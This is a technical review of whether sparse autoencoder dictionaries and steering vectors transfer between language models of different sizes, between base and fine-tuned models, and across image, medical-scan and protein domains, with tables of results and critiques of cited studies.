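A probe needs only a few latents, so it may work even when the whole SAE reconstructs badly. Chen and colleagues chose up to 50 latents of a Pythia-70M SAE for each of eight classification tasks, then moved them to Pythia-160M. When they refitted the classifier's weights on the larger model, accuracy was almost as high as with latents from an SAE trained on that model. With the original weights, the probes still beat random latents on most tasks, but not on those about code and language identity. The moved latents therefore kept most of the information, but not always at the strength the original classifier relied on.

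Language steering shows more clearly where the map fails. For each of 20 European languages, the researchers took the difference between the average activations on that language and on English. They moved this vector from Gemma-2-2B to 9B, reset its strength using text in the target language, and added it while the model answered 163 English prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers in the target language for some of these languages.

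| Language | 2B with its own vector | 9B with its own vector | 9B with the 2B vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 55 | 0 |

The moved vector worked on more than half of the prompts for six languages and on 4% or fewer for twelve others. The French result is odd because the comparison vector failed on the 9B model, for unclear reasons. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese show the same pattern.

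Each model can be steered into Greek with its own vector, so both have a suitable direction, but the map doesn't turn one model's vector into the other's. Vectors generally transferred better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, the text the researchers used to fit the map. The researchers also got weak results when they moved vectors for following formatting instructions between the chat versions of the models. They suspect that the special markers in chat prompts cause this, because OpenWebText doesn't contain them.

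Other studies have moved steering vectors over larger differences in size. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) also moved vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. On most of their multiple-choice tests, the moved vectors shifted the answers much as the 9B model's own vectors did. They fitted each map on text resembling the model's training data, and for the chat models, one third of the text was chat logs. They note that Oozeer and colleagues (2025) reported mixed or negative results with affine maps. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a map using only the vectors each model uses to score possible next tokens, so neither model has to be run on any text. In most cases, steering vectors moved this way from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models affected the 8B model similarly to its own vectors.

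The largest jump in model size is from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, in *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026). Vitenko built a direction on Qwen3-1.7B that makes the model produce less text doubting its own reasoning, then mapped it to three larger Qwen3 models. With its strength tuned for each model, the direction shortened answers to maths questions by 30–35%. Random directions mapped the same way made answers longer. On competition problems, Vitenko's direction reduced accuracy by 3–7 percentage points at every size.

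The same study shows why a successful steering vector is weak evidence that a whole dictionary will transfer. Vitenko also moved a tool for reading activations, in which one network describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. This tool isn't an SAE, but it faces the same problem. It explained 63% of the variance on the 1.7B model, 33% on the 8B model and 39% on the 30B model. The descriptions only weakly reflected differences between the models in how likely each was to start doubting (correlations of 0.07 to 0.19). They mostly described the text that both models had read. An auditor examining a larger model would need to know what it does differently, and a moved reading tool may be worst at detecting those differences.

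A steering vector can work even if its direction is only roughly right, because a researcher can increase its strength until the behaviour changes. An SAE needs thousands of directions to be right at once, and researchers don't adjust each latent by hand.

### How similar are the feature spaces?

A linear map can move a dictionary well only if the two models arrange their features in similar ways. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested for this similarity using separately trained SAEs. They paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly, then compared how the paired directions were arranged.

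The middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and 9B scored 0.70 on SVCCA, which measures how well two sets of vectors line up after the best linear transformation of each. Random pairs scored 0.009. The score was only 0.195 on a stricter measure of whether latents that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. These results support using a stitch, because a linear map can stretch and skew a space as well as rotate it, but they don't suggest that the two spaces have the same shape.

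The high score applies only to the roughly 10–30% of latent pairs that remained after filtering. The researchers removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, pairs without a shared word among their top tokens, and cases where several latents had the same partner. For Gemma, they also measured the correlations on only 22,500 tokens of web text. A latent that fires once per million tokens would almost certainly not have fired in that sample, so the study provides little evidence about specialist concepts.

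Bello and colleagues offer a second argument for similar feature spaces that looks much weaker. They fitted a linear map between the decoders of two Gemma Scope SAEs, one for each model size, and reported an error of about 114, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. They considered this small. But if all 16,384 writing directions have length 1, as is standard, the total to be explained is only $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$. Fitting a set of random directions of length 1 from 3,584 unrelated columns would leave an error of about

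$$128\sqrt{1 - 3{,}584/16{,}384} \approx 113$$

so the result is about what chance would give. The random matrices in the paper had much larger errors, perhaps because their entries were larger. The fit also assumes that latent 1 in one SAE corresponds to latent 1 in the other, which is unlikely. The steering results don't depend on this calculation.

### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can also train one dictionary for several models from the start, rather than moving a finished one. A crosscoder computes a single set of latents from the activations of all the models together and uses them to reconstruct each model's activations. Researchers mostly use crosscoders to find differences between models. Crosscoders are less suited to analyzing one model alone, because their latents need input from all the models.

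Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, designed a shared dictionary to avoid this problem. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but latent $i$ is meant to stand for the same thing in every model. During training, the models choose the active latents together:

$$I = \text{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{\mathbf{a}_m}{\|\mathbf{a}_m\|}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{a}_m$ contains the latents' values for model $m$. Dividing by the length stops the model with the largest activations from dominating the choice. Half of the time, one randomly chosen model selects the latents alone, so that the dictionary also works with a single model. The loss also rewards reconstructing one model's activation from another model's latents.

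The researchers trained the shared dictionary on four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The models have different tokenizers, so the researchers matched stretches of text instead of single tokens. When applied to one model at a time, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. A crosscoder explained only 57.4% in their comparison, mainly because it did very badly on Gemma 3.

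They then attached new models without changing the existing latents or their labels. For each new model, they ran the same text through it and the old models, used the latents that the old models activated to determine which should be active, and trained only the new model's encoder and decoder. The table shows the variance explained by this method and by two that need less compute, as a percentage of the variance that a separate SAE explains.

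| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder and decoder | 98.4 | 97.2 |
| New decoder only | 79.5 | 88.1 |
| Linear alignment with an existing model | 69.2 | 67.0 |

The linear method resembles the one in *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), which aligns a new model with a concept space that already has labels. *Atlas-Alignment* reports robust transfer of meanings and good control over the output, though reconstruction was not its main aim. Its results are still consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that a linear map partly transfers a dictionary to a new model, and that training the encoder and decoder closes most of the remaining gap.

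Again, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the labels remain accurate. Only about 17% of the shared latents had a description that was clear for at least one model, though these descriptions stayed fairly clear across all four. A latent's effects on different models' outputs were only moderately correlated, at around 0.5. Ognev and colleagues used English educational web pages and models of similar size. A shared dictionary for a 1B and a 70B model, or for medical text, remains untested.

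### Moving a domain-trained SAE

No published study appears to have used a stitch to move a domain-trained SAE to a larger model. O'Neill and colleagues trained separate medical SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and 9B, and Chen and colleagues moved only general SAEs. Lan and colleagues compared feature spaces but left models specialised in one domain as an open question.

The main extra risk is that the map was fitted on general text. The fit minimises average error, so rare features have little influence on it, just as they have little influence on an SAE trained on web text. Suppose a medical feature has size $s$ in both models and occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens. Other activity along the same direction in the model being mapped has an average squared size of $\sigma^2$ and is unrelated to the feature's direction in the other model. The best linear fit then preserves this share of the feature's size:

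$$g = \frac{p\,s^2}{p\,s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

The medical feature from the earlier example has size 5. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.001, $g$ is about 0.02 on web text, where the feature occurs once per million tokens, and about 0.93 on medical text, where it occurs once per 2,000 tokens. With the web-fitted map, the moved latent would get an input of about 0.12 instead of 5. The medical SAE would contain the right latent, but that input is probably too low to activate it on the larger model.

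If one linear map relates the two models exactly, a map fitted on common features may also carry rare ones correctly. A linear map from 2,304 dimensions is fixed once you know where it sends 2,304 independent directions, and varied web text may be enough to determine them all. The formula above describes what happens when the relation is only approximate. The failures with Greek and Czech, and perhaps with chat markers, suggest that it is approximate enough to cause problems with text that is rare in OpenWebText. But medical English differs less from ordinary English than other languages do, so a medical SAE may well lose less.

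Researchers could run a first test without an SAE by sending the 9B model's activations on medical text through the round trip and comparing the added loss with the 0.30 found on web text. If the added loss were much higher on medical text, they could fit a new stitch on that text. O'Neill and colleagues used 50 million medical tokens, about twice as many as Chen and colleagues used for Gemma. In a full experiment, researchers would move a medical SAE and a general SAE, each with a stitch fitted on web text and again with one fitted on medical text, and compare all four results with a medical SAE trained on the 9B model. The existing medical SAEs aren't quite suitable for this, because both come from layer 20, while the stitch pairs layer 20 of the 2B model with layer 33 of the 9B model.

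Even a perfect map couldn't supply medical features that only the larger model has. The larger model may distinguish between diseases that the smaller one confuses, and the smaller model's dictionary would have no latents for those distinctions. Further training on the larger model's medical activations could add them, but Koriagin and colleagues estimate that 50 million tokens are also enough to train a narrow SAE on the larger model from scratch. Moving the old dictionary is therefore mainly worthwhile if its labels remain correct, which still has to be measured.

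## Does a dictionary survive fine-tuning of the model it was made for?

Many specialised models are fine-tuned from general ones, so anyone who wants to interpret a medical or coding model can often find an SAE for the original model. Reusing that SAE is much easier than moving one to a larger model. Fine-tuning keeps the residual stream the same length and usually changes the weights only slightly, so most directions should keep their roles, and the SAE should work without a learned map between the two models. In most tests so far, the old SAE has reconstructed the tuned model's activations fairly well. There is less evidence on whether its labels still hold and whether it can capture what the tuning added.

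### From base models to chat models

The first systematic test was Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues' *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024). They trained one SAE on a base model and another on its chat version, using a middle layer and text from the Pile for both, then swapped them. On Mistral-7B, the chat model had nearly the same next-token loss with the base model's SAE as with its own, although the base SAE used more active latents. Results for the small Qwen 1.5 model were similar. When the chat version of Mistral answered about 50 instructions, both SAEs reconstructed the activations less well than on the Pile, but the base SAE did about as well as the chat SAE.

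The SAEs transferred with two exceptions. They failed badly on a few tokens with unusually large activations, mostly line breaks and the first token of a text. These made up only about 0.2% of Mistral's tokens, but the errors spread through later layers, so the researchers excluded these tokens from most tests. The SAEs also didn't transfer between the base and chat versions of the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights differ more than usual.

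On Mistral, training the base SAE on the chat model's activations for another 5 million tokens fixed the problem with large activations. The SAE then reconstructed about as well as a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. The researchers didn't check whether its latents were equally interpretable or whether the old labels still fitted.

### Feature drift

Kissane and colleagues concluded that the activations of base and chat models are often very similar. *Gemma Scope* (2024) suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes the weight of existing features and adds a few chat-specific ones. In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues tested a version of this idea and propose that the dictionary's directions remain useful after tuning, but that the model uses them in different contexts.

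They studied six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. For every base model and depth, they trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100 on 2 billion tokens of web text. Switching from web text to chat logs on the base model raised unexplained variance by about 5%. Also switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. The paper doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points. The change of text raised unexplained variance about twice as much as the change of model, which fits the earlier finding that training text mattered more than model version.

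SAEs trained on the chat models with chat logs did about 9% better than the transferred ones. That gap reflects differences in both the training text and the model, so a base-model SAE trained on chat logs might close much of it. The Qwen2.5 models lost very little in any setting, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in the base models' training data.

To test whether similar activations could explain the transfer, they ran each pair on identical web text and kept only the tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13–17% of tokens, depending on depth. They then calculated two ratios:

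$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(\mathbf{y},\,\hat{\mathbf{y}})}{\text{MSE}(\mathbf{y},\,\mathbf{x})}, \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ are the base and chat activations, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the base SAE's reconstruction of $\mathbf{y}$, and $F_{\text{base}}$ and $F_{\text{chat}}$ are the sets of active latents. The explained ratio is below 1 if the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, and it was between 0.3 and 0.7. The intersection ratio measures the overlap between the two sets, and it was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model had 100 active latents, they would share between 18 and 67.

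The SAE therefore does more than reproduce what the two models have in common. But more than 80% of tokens had similar activations, so similarity explains much of the transfer. An explained ratio of 0.5 also doesn't guarantee a good reconstruction. If two activations of equal length have a cosine of 0.6, the squared distance between them is 80% of their squared length. The SAE would still miss half of that, or 40% of the squared length.

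The low overlap is harder to interpret because a TopK SAE can swap its weakest active latents after a small change in the activation. Adding random noise to the base activations, matched in size to the change from fine-tuning, would show how much overlap is lost without any fine-tuning.

### What drift does to an old label

A label summarises the text on which a latent fired in the original model. Fine-tuning can change when the model produces the direction that the latent detects, even though the direction itself stays fixed in the SAE. Suppose a latent fires on 10 of every 10,000 tokens in the base model, and 9 of them are about weapons. If the fine-tuned chat model also produces this direction when it is about to refuse a request, that might add 20 tokens per 10,000. The label "weapons" would then fit only 9 of 30 activations. Fine-tuning also changes the layers that use this direction,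 so the latent may affect the output differently.

Galichin and colleagues found signs of such a change in refusal. In Gemma-2-2B, they ranked latents by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only 5 of the top 64 latents were on both lists. Interventions confirmed that the chat model's latents influence refusal. Someone who chose latents to monitor using the base model would have missed most of those on the chat model's list.

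The researchers used a chat template for the chat model and plain text for the base model, so some of the difference may also come from the prompt format. Running the chat model on plain text as well would help separate the effect of the format from that of fine-tuning.

I think the paper is good evidence that fine-tuning reuses old directions, but much weaker evidence that it adds no new ones. In the refusal result, the best combination of the chat model's 64 latents had a cosine of 0.51 with the true refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the base model's 64. Even a cosine of 0.51 leaves about 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained. Some of the remainder may come from other old latents, but some may be new.

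### The test on MedGemma

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (March 2026) reports the most direct test on a medical model, MedGemma-4B. General SAEs with an L0 of 70 to 76 explained about 99.7% of the variance on both medical and general prompts, and the paper concludes that they remain valid after medical training.

The paper is inconsistent about which model the SAEs were trained on. The main text says "base Gemma" and an appendix says "base Gemma 2", but the reference list gives a Gemma Scope 2 release for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. (Gemma Scope 2 is the second set of SAEs, not a set for Gemma 2.) *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) used an SAE from the same series and describes it as made for that Gemma 3 model, whose residual stream has 2,560 entries, a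 different length from those of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

The reference list is therefore probably right, and MedGemma-4B is presumably a descendant of Gemma 3. If so, the SAEs were trained on a model that already had chat training, and the test covers only the step from a general chat model to a medical one.

The scores on MedGemma look too good. The SAEs left less than 0.3% of the variance unexplained, while in Chen and colleagues' tests, a Gemma Scope SAE with a similar L0 left 21% unexplained on Gemma-2-2B, the model it was made for. Massive activations could explain some of this difference. Delisle and Tan found that in Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the main direction was about 2.1 times the overall unexplained share. Applying that factor to MedGemma would raise the unexplained share on medical prompts only from 0.28% to about 0.6%.

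But the factor depends heavily on which tokens are included. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, excluding the first position cut the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. The MedGemma paper doesn't mention excluding any tokens. If the main direction held 98.6% of the variance, an overall error of 0.28% would mean an error of 20% outside that direction.

The variance calculation could also inflate the score. The paper divides the squared error by the variance of the activations, but doesn't specify whether it subtracts a separate average for each entry. Suppose one entry averages 100 and another averages 0, each with a variance of 1. If a single average of 50 is used for both, the variance is 2,501. An SAE that always output 100 and 0 would then appear to explain 99.96% of the variance, even though it captured none of the variation between tokens.

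The result probably rules out a complete failure, but it doesn't show how much worse the dictionary works after the medical training. To measure that, the researchers would need to run the same prompts through the original Gemma 3 model and report the added loss for both models.

One of the dictionary's latents, at layer 17, was strongly active when a question asked whether a finding was present and inactive when it asked whether the finding could be ruled out. In one case where rewording a question had changed MedGemma's answer, undoing the change in this latent reversed 28% of the shift, compared with an average of 8% for ten other latents. The researchers worked out what the latent responds to by testing it on MedGemma, so this shows that the old directions can be useful but doesn't test whether the old labels still apply.

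### Where reuse breaks down

A course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tested two models with heavier specialisation: a version of Mistral-7B tuned on maths problems and a version of the first-generation Gemma 2B tuned on Python code. The arrows in the table point from the original model to the tuned one, and the last column compares each latent's activations in the two models.

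| Tuned model | Average cosine between activations | Explained variance | Added loss | Average correlation per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, maths | 0.96 | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Gemma, Python | 0.67 | 0.97 → −10.27 | 0.51 → 4.21 | 0.39 |

On the Gemma model, the squared error was about 11 times the variance, so predicting the average activation every time would have been far more accurate. About 10% of the sampled latents still had a correlation above 0.8, so a few may have kept their meaning. On Mistral, explained variance fell by 10 points, but the added loss hardly changed.

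Tuning on code may not have caused the Gemma failure. The Python model was made from the chat version of Gemma 2B, and Kissane and colleagues had already found that SAEs don't transfer between that version and the base model. The project also ran both tuned models only on the SAEs' original training text, and the changes might be larger on maths or code.

Comparing activations before reusing an old SAE is still a sensible check because it needs no training. If two activations have equal length, the squared distance between them is 8% of the squared length of either at a cosine of 0.96, and 66% at 0.67. However, two models are too few to set a threshold.

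A dictionary can score low on a tuned model for reasons other than the tuning. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), an SAE for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B explained only 50% of the variance in the chat version's activations at a late layer. Without the base model's score on the same prompts, we can't tell how much of the unexplained variance comes from the tuning, the prompts or the layer.

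One latent from that SAE was still useful. It was active on every answer in which the model declined because of its knowledge cutoff. Adding the latent's direction to the activation made the model start with a typical opening for such an answer in all 30 test cases, but only about a third of the full answers declined.

There seem to be no direct tests of whether a dictionary still works after a model is trained to reason or trained further on a large specialist corpus. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while training on another model's reasoning can teach it new ones. An old dictionary might therefore survive reinforcement learning better than training on another model's reasoning, but the study didn't test this.

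### Reconstructing a tuned model and finding what changed

An old dictionary can reconstruct most of a tuned model's activations and still miss what the tuning added. Suppose the dictionary has latents for the first two of three directions. On the same token, the original model's activation is (10, 0, 0) and the tuned model's is (9, 3, 1). The SAE reconstructs the tuned activation as (9, 3, 0), which keeps 90 of its 91 units of squared length. Comparing the latents would correctly show less of the first feature and more of the second, but it would miss the third, which is the only new feature.

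To measure this, one can ask how much of the change between the models the dictionary explains:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{x}) - (\hat{\mathbf{y}}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{x}\|_2^2}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction of the original model's activation. In the example, $C$ is 10/11, or about 91%. Unlike the explained ratio, $C$ doesn't count errors that the SAE makes equally on both models. But $C$ can be high even when the SAE misses a small, important addition, so one also has to look at what is left over.

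In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B on 817 maths examples and applied the same existing SAE to the model before and after. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change in latent activations. Switching off the most changed latents quickly reduced accuracy on maths problems, while switching off random ones did not.

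Random latents are a weak control because most of them are inactive on any given token. A better control would be latents that are equally active on maths but didn't change. Zhang and colleagues also assume that each latent keeps its meaning after tuning, and their method can't detect a feature that has no latent in the old SAE.

Training a new SAE on the tuned model can add such latents, but better reconstruction doesn't make an SAE more useful for every task. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs for fine-tuned models had lower error and fewer active latents than those for the base models, yet the base models' SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) instead uses crosscoders to find what tuning changed.

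When a search of the latents finds nothing, the model may lack the feature or the SAE may have failed to capture it, as with a domain-trained SAE. In the Qwen3 study, one latent marks declined answers, but a search of all 32,768 latents for one that marks made-up answers found only latents for topics, phrasing and formatting. The SAE left half of the variance unexplained, so the model may still have such a feature.

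## Do dictionaries for medical images, proteins and molecules transfer?

Researchers can test a base model's SAE on a fine-tuned version of that model, such as MedGemma. Models trained from scratch on protein sequences or chemical structures have no such base model, and a dictionary trained on web text can't serve as a baseline because these models don't take English text as input. The useful comparisons are between datasets for one model, or between models of the same kind. Researchers have reused trained dictionaries on new photographs, scans from new hospitals and new molecules, with mixed but fairly encouraging results. For protein models of different sizes, they have only used the same method to train a new dictionary for each model.

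### What an activation represents, and how to check a latent

SAEs work on protein and molecular models much as they do on text models. A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. The smallest version of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, has 8 million parameters and represents each amino acid with 320 numbers per layer. A molecular model takes molecules written in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a string of atoms, bonds, ring numbers and brackets. Ethanol, for example, is CCO.

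Image SAEs often work differently from language-model SAEs. In the studies below, the SAE decomposes a single embedding of each image. A latent can therefore indicate that a scan shows a liver but not where the liver is, and L0 counts active latents per image. There is no next-token loss to recover, so researchers test the latents by using them to classify or retrieve images.

An advantage of proteins is that experts have already annotated many of them. Swiss-Prot, a curated database, marks which parts of a protein form a binding site, a domain (a section with its own structure or function) and so on. *InterPLM* compares each latent with 433 such concepts. The ordinary F1 score would be unfair to narrow latents. One latent fires on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect but its recall is 0.011, so its F1 score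 would be about 0.02. The researchers therefore count precision per amino acid but recall per domain:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active amino acids inside the concept}}{\text{all active amino acids}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with a correct activation}}{\text{all domains of that type}}$$

The latent now scores 1, so a high score means that a latent reliably marks a kind of domain, even if the latent covers very little of the domain.

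By this measure, up to 2,548 latents per layer of the small ESM-2 had an F1 score above 0.5 for at least one concept, covering up to 143 concepts, compared with at most 46 neurons per layer, covering 15 concepts. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights, no latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds still matched single types of amino acid. Latents that match single input symbols are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned.

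The annotations also label fewer than 20% of the latents, and a label can be too narrow. Three latents matched TonB-dependent receptors, a type of barrel-shaped protein, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611, but the second and third also fire on other barrel-shaped proteins. On a set of proteins without these receptors, the label would be wrong every time either of those two latents fired.

### From one set of photographs to another

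*Beyond the Hard Budget* has the clearest two-way test of dictionary reuse outside language. For three image encoders, the researchers trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and on Open Images, which is more varied. They then ran each SAE on the other dataset without retraining.

Besides explained variance, they measured how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other. For latent $j$, the monosemanticity score is

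$$\text{MS}_j = \frac{\sum_{i<i'} \tilde{z}_j^{(i)}\,\tilde{z}_j^{(i')}\,s_{ii'}}{\sum_{i<i'} \tilde{z}_j^{(i)}\,\tilde{z}_j^{(i')}}$$

where $\tilde{z}_j^{(i)}$ is the latent's activation on image $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{ii'}$ is the cosine between the embeddings of two images. The table gives results for ordinary TopK SAEs with 64 active latents. "Own" means an SAE trained on the same dataset as the test images, and "moved" means one trained on the other dataset.

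| Encoder | Test images | Explained variance, own | Explained variance, moved | Monosemanticity, own | Monosemanticity, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Open Images | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.386 | 0.427 |
| CLIP | ImageNet | 0.824 | 0.735 | 0.464 | 0.410 |
| SigLIP2 | Open Images | 0.752 | 0.742 | 0.519 | 0.552 |
| SigLIP2 | ImageNet | 0.827 | 0.705 | 0.576 | 0.525 |
| Supervised ViT | Open Images | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.129 | 0.169 |
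| Supervised ViT | ImageNet | 0.808 | 0.708 | 0.239 | 0.128 |

SAEs trained on ImageNet reconstruct Open Images almost as well as those trained on Open Images. On ImageNet, however, SAEs trained on Open Images explain 9 to 12 percentage points less variance than those trained on ImageNet. The pattern is similar with 32 and 128 active latents.

With CLIP, the ImageNet SAE transfers better than the Open Images SAE. It scores 0.759 on Open Images, and no SAE in the table scores higher there. The Open Images SAE scores 0.735 on ImageNet, well below the ImageNet SAE's 0.824. Comparing each SAE only with its score on its own training dataset would suggest the opposite, because the ImageNet SAE drops from 0.824 to 0.759 while the Open Images SAE drops only from 0.758 to 0.735.

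The amount of data might explain the asymmetry, but variety doesn't, since the SAE trained on the more varied dataset transfers worse. ImageNet supplied 1.28 million training images and Open Images 0.51 million, and every SAE made 50 passes over its data, so the Open Images SAEs also had fewer training steps. If the trend that Koriagin and colleagues found for text held for images, an SAE with 8,192 latents would need 10–20 million different activations, far more than either dataset provides. Training on equally large samples of both datasets would show whether size is the reason.

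The monosemanticity scores look even better for reuse. On Open Images, latents trained on ImageNet were more coherent than those trained on Open Images, for every encoder and sparsity level. However, the score doesn't test whether a latent keeps its meaning across datasets. A latent that fires on zebras in one dataset and striped shirts in the other could score well on both. The researchers checked latents against category labels only for SAEs trained and tested on ImageNet.

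The paper introduces two extra penalties for TopK SAEs. One shrinks latents that were not among the $k$ selected, and the other concentrates the activation on fewer latents. Both usually made latents more coherent, and most of the gain remained when the SAE was applied to a different dataset. With CLIP, for example, the first penalty raised the ImageNet SAE's score from 0.464 to 0.505 on ImageNet and from 0.427 to 0.460 on Open Images. The researchers don't claim that the penalties reduce the loss from switching datasets. Both datasets also consist of everyday photographs, so these results don't show how well an ImageNet dictionary would work on X-rays.

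### CT and MRI scans from other hospitals

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained separate SAEs on embeddings from two encoders, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3. The data consisted of 909,873 two-dimensional slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. The researchers kept scans from three of the ten contributing institutions out of training.

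The study tested retrieval by taking 1,000 slices from the withheld institutions and searching for similar images using only the most active latents. With five latents, the retrieved images had an average cosine similarity of 0.954 to the original for BiomedParse, compared with 0.976 when the search used the whole embedding. For DINOv3, the figures were 0.831 and 0.895. The dictionaries therefore kept working at new sites, but how well is harder to say because the study gives no figure for randomly paired slices. Searching with only one latent still gave 0.929 for BiomedParse, so that model's embeddings may all be fairly similar.

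This is dictionary reuse, but only across hospitals within one collection. Wesp and colleagues don't compare familiar with unfamiliar institutions or break the results down by scanner or body part, so we can't tell how much worse the features perform when the hospital, scanner or body part changes. The collection also contains only normal anatomy, so by the frequency argument we shouldn't expect an SAE trained on it to learn latents for tumours or fractures, which a radiologist would most want to find.

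Using 10 latents, the SAEs recovered 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUC on anatomical classification tasks and 82.4% of DINOv3's. These percentages are high partly because they are measured from zero, while guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. BiomedParse's full embedding scored 0.907, so guessing would count as recovering about 55% of its AUC, and the 10 latents scored about 0.80. Measured from 0.5, the 10 latents recovered about 73% of the performance for BiomedParse and 61% for DINOv3.

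Latents from DINOv3, a general image encoder, were easier to interpret than latents from BiomedParse, a biomedical one. An AI judge saw the images that activate a latent and chose its description from five options. It chose correctly for 170 of 250 DINOv3 latents and 141 of 250 BiomedParse latents, compared with about 50 expected from guessing. In a single demonstration, the researchers also searched for abdominal CT slices by description. The search worked with DINOv3's dictionary, which had three latents specific to the abdomen on CT. BiomedParse's dictionary had none, and the search returned images of the chest. So even for medical images, a dictionary made from a general encoder may be the better one to reuse.

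An encoder with random weights gave explained variances between 0.587 and 0.915, which overlapped with those of both trained encoders, but its latents were much worse for classification. A test on new scanners would therefore need anatomical labels as well as explained variance.

### Small and large protein models

In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) compared SAEs for the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 with SAEs for the 3-billion-parameter version. Every SAE had 20,480 latents, with 100 active per amino acid. They tried both TopK and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested parts of its dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, so that the first latents learn broad features. They used *InterPLM*'s scoring method and counted a concept as found if at least one latent had an F1 score above 0.5.

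| | 8M, TopK | 8M, Matryoshka | 3B, TopK | 3B, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All concepts (476) | 95 | 72 | 233 | 233 |
| Domains (256) | 72 | 50 | 195 | 193 |
| Regions (55) | 13 | 10 | 20 | 19 |
| Short motifs (37) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

The larger model's SAEs found at least twice as many concepts, and most of the additional concepts were protein domains. Each SAE was newly trained, so only the method was reused. The increase suggests that the larger model represents more biological concepts in a form that an SAE can find.

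Some of the gap may come from the training recipe. One hundred active latents is a lot for a vector of 320 numbers, so the sparsity constraint on the small model's SAE was weak. *InterPLM* found up to 143 of 433 concepts (33%) in the same small model, compared with at most 20% here, although its concept list and SAEs were somewhat different. Even 33% is well below the 49% that Parsan and colleagues found in the large model.

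A stitch can't add concepts that the small model's dictionary lacks, so moving that dictionary to the large model would probably carry over at most about 95 concepts. A new SAE trained on the large model finds 233.

Parsan and colleagues also tested whether a trained dictionary could be used for a different task. ESMFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, takes its input from the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2. They removed the contributions of all layers except the last, and replaced that layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction. On 17 test proteins, the average error rose only from 2.9 to 3.2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), whereas removing all of ESM-2's input raised it to 15.1. The SAE was not trained to predict shapes, yet its latents evidently keep most of the information needed to do so.

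*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* tests transfer to mutated proteins. It trains SAEs on normal proteins and then reads their latents on variants with one changed amino acid. Proteins had lost more function in laboratory measurements when the mutation pushed a concept's latent below its normal level at more positions. The SAEs were not trained on those measurements, so this is good evidence that the old labels remain informative on mutants. But changing one amino acid is a very small change of domain.

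Applying an SAE to a protein family missing from its training data would be a harder test. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that ESM-2 represents a protein with both generic features and features specific to its family. The SAE's generic latents would therefore probably transfer, but it would probably lack latents specific to the new family. Researchers could check this by leaving a family out of the training data.

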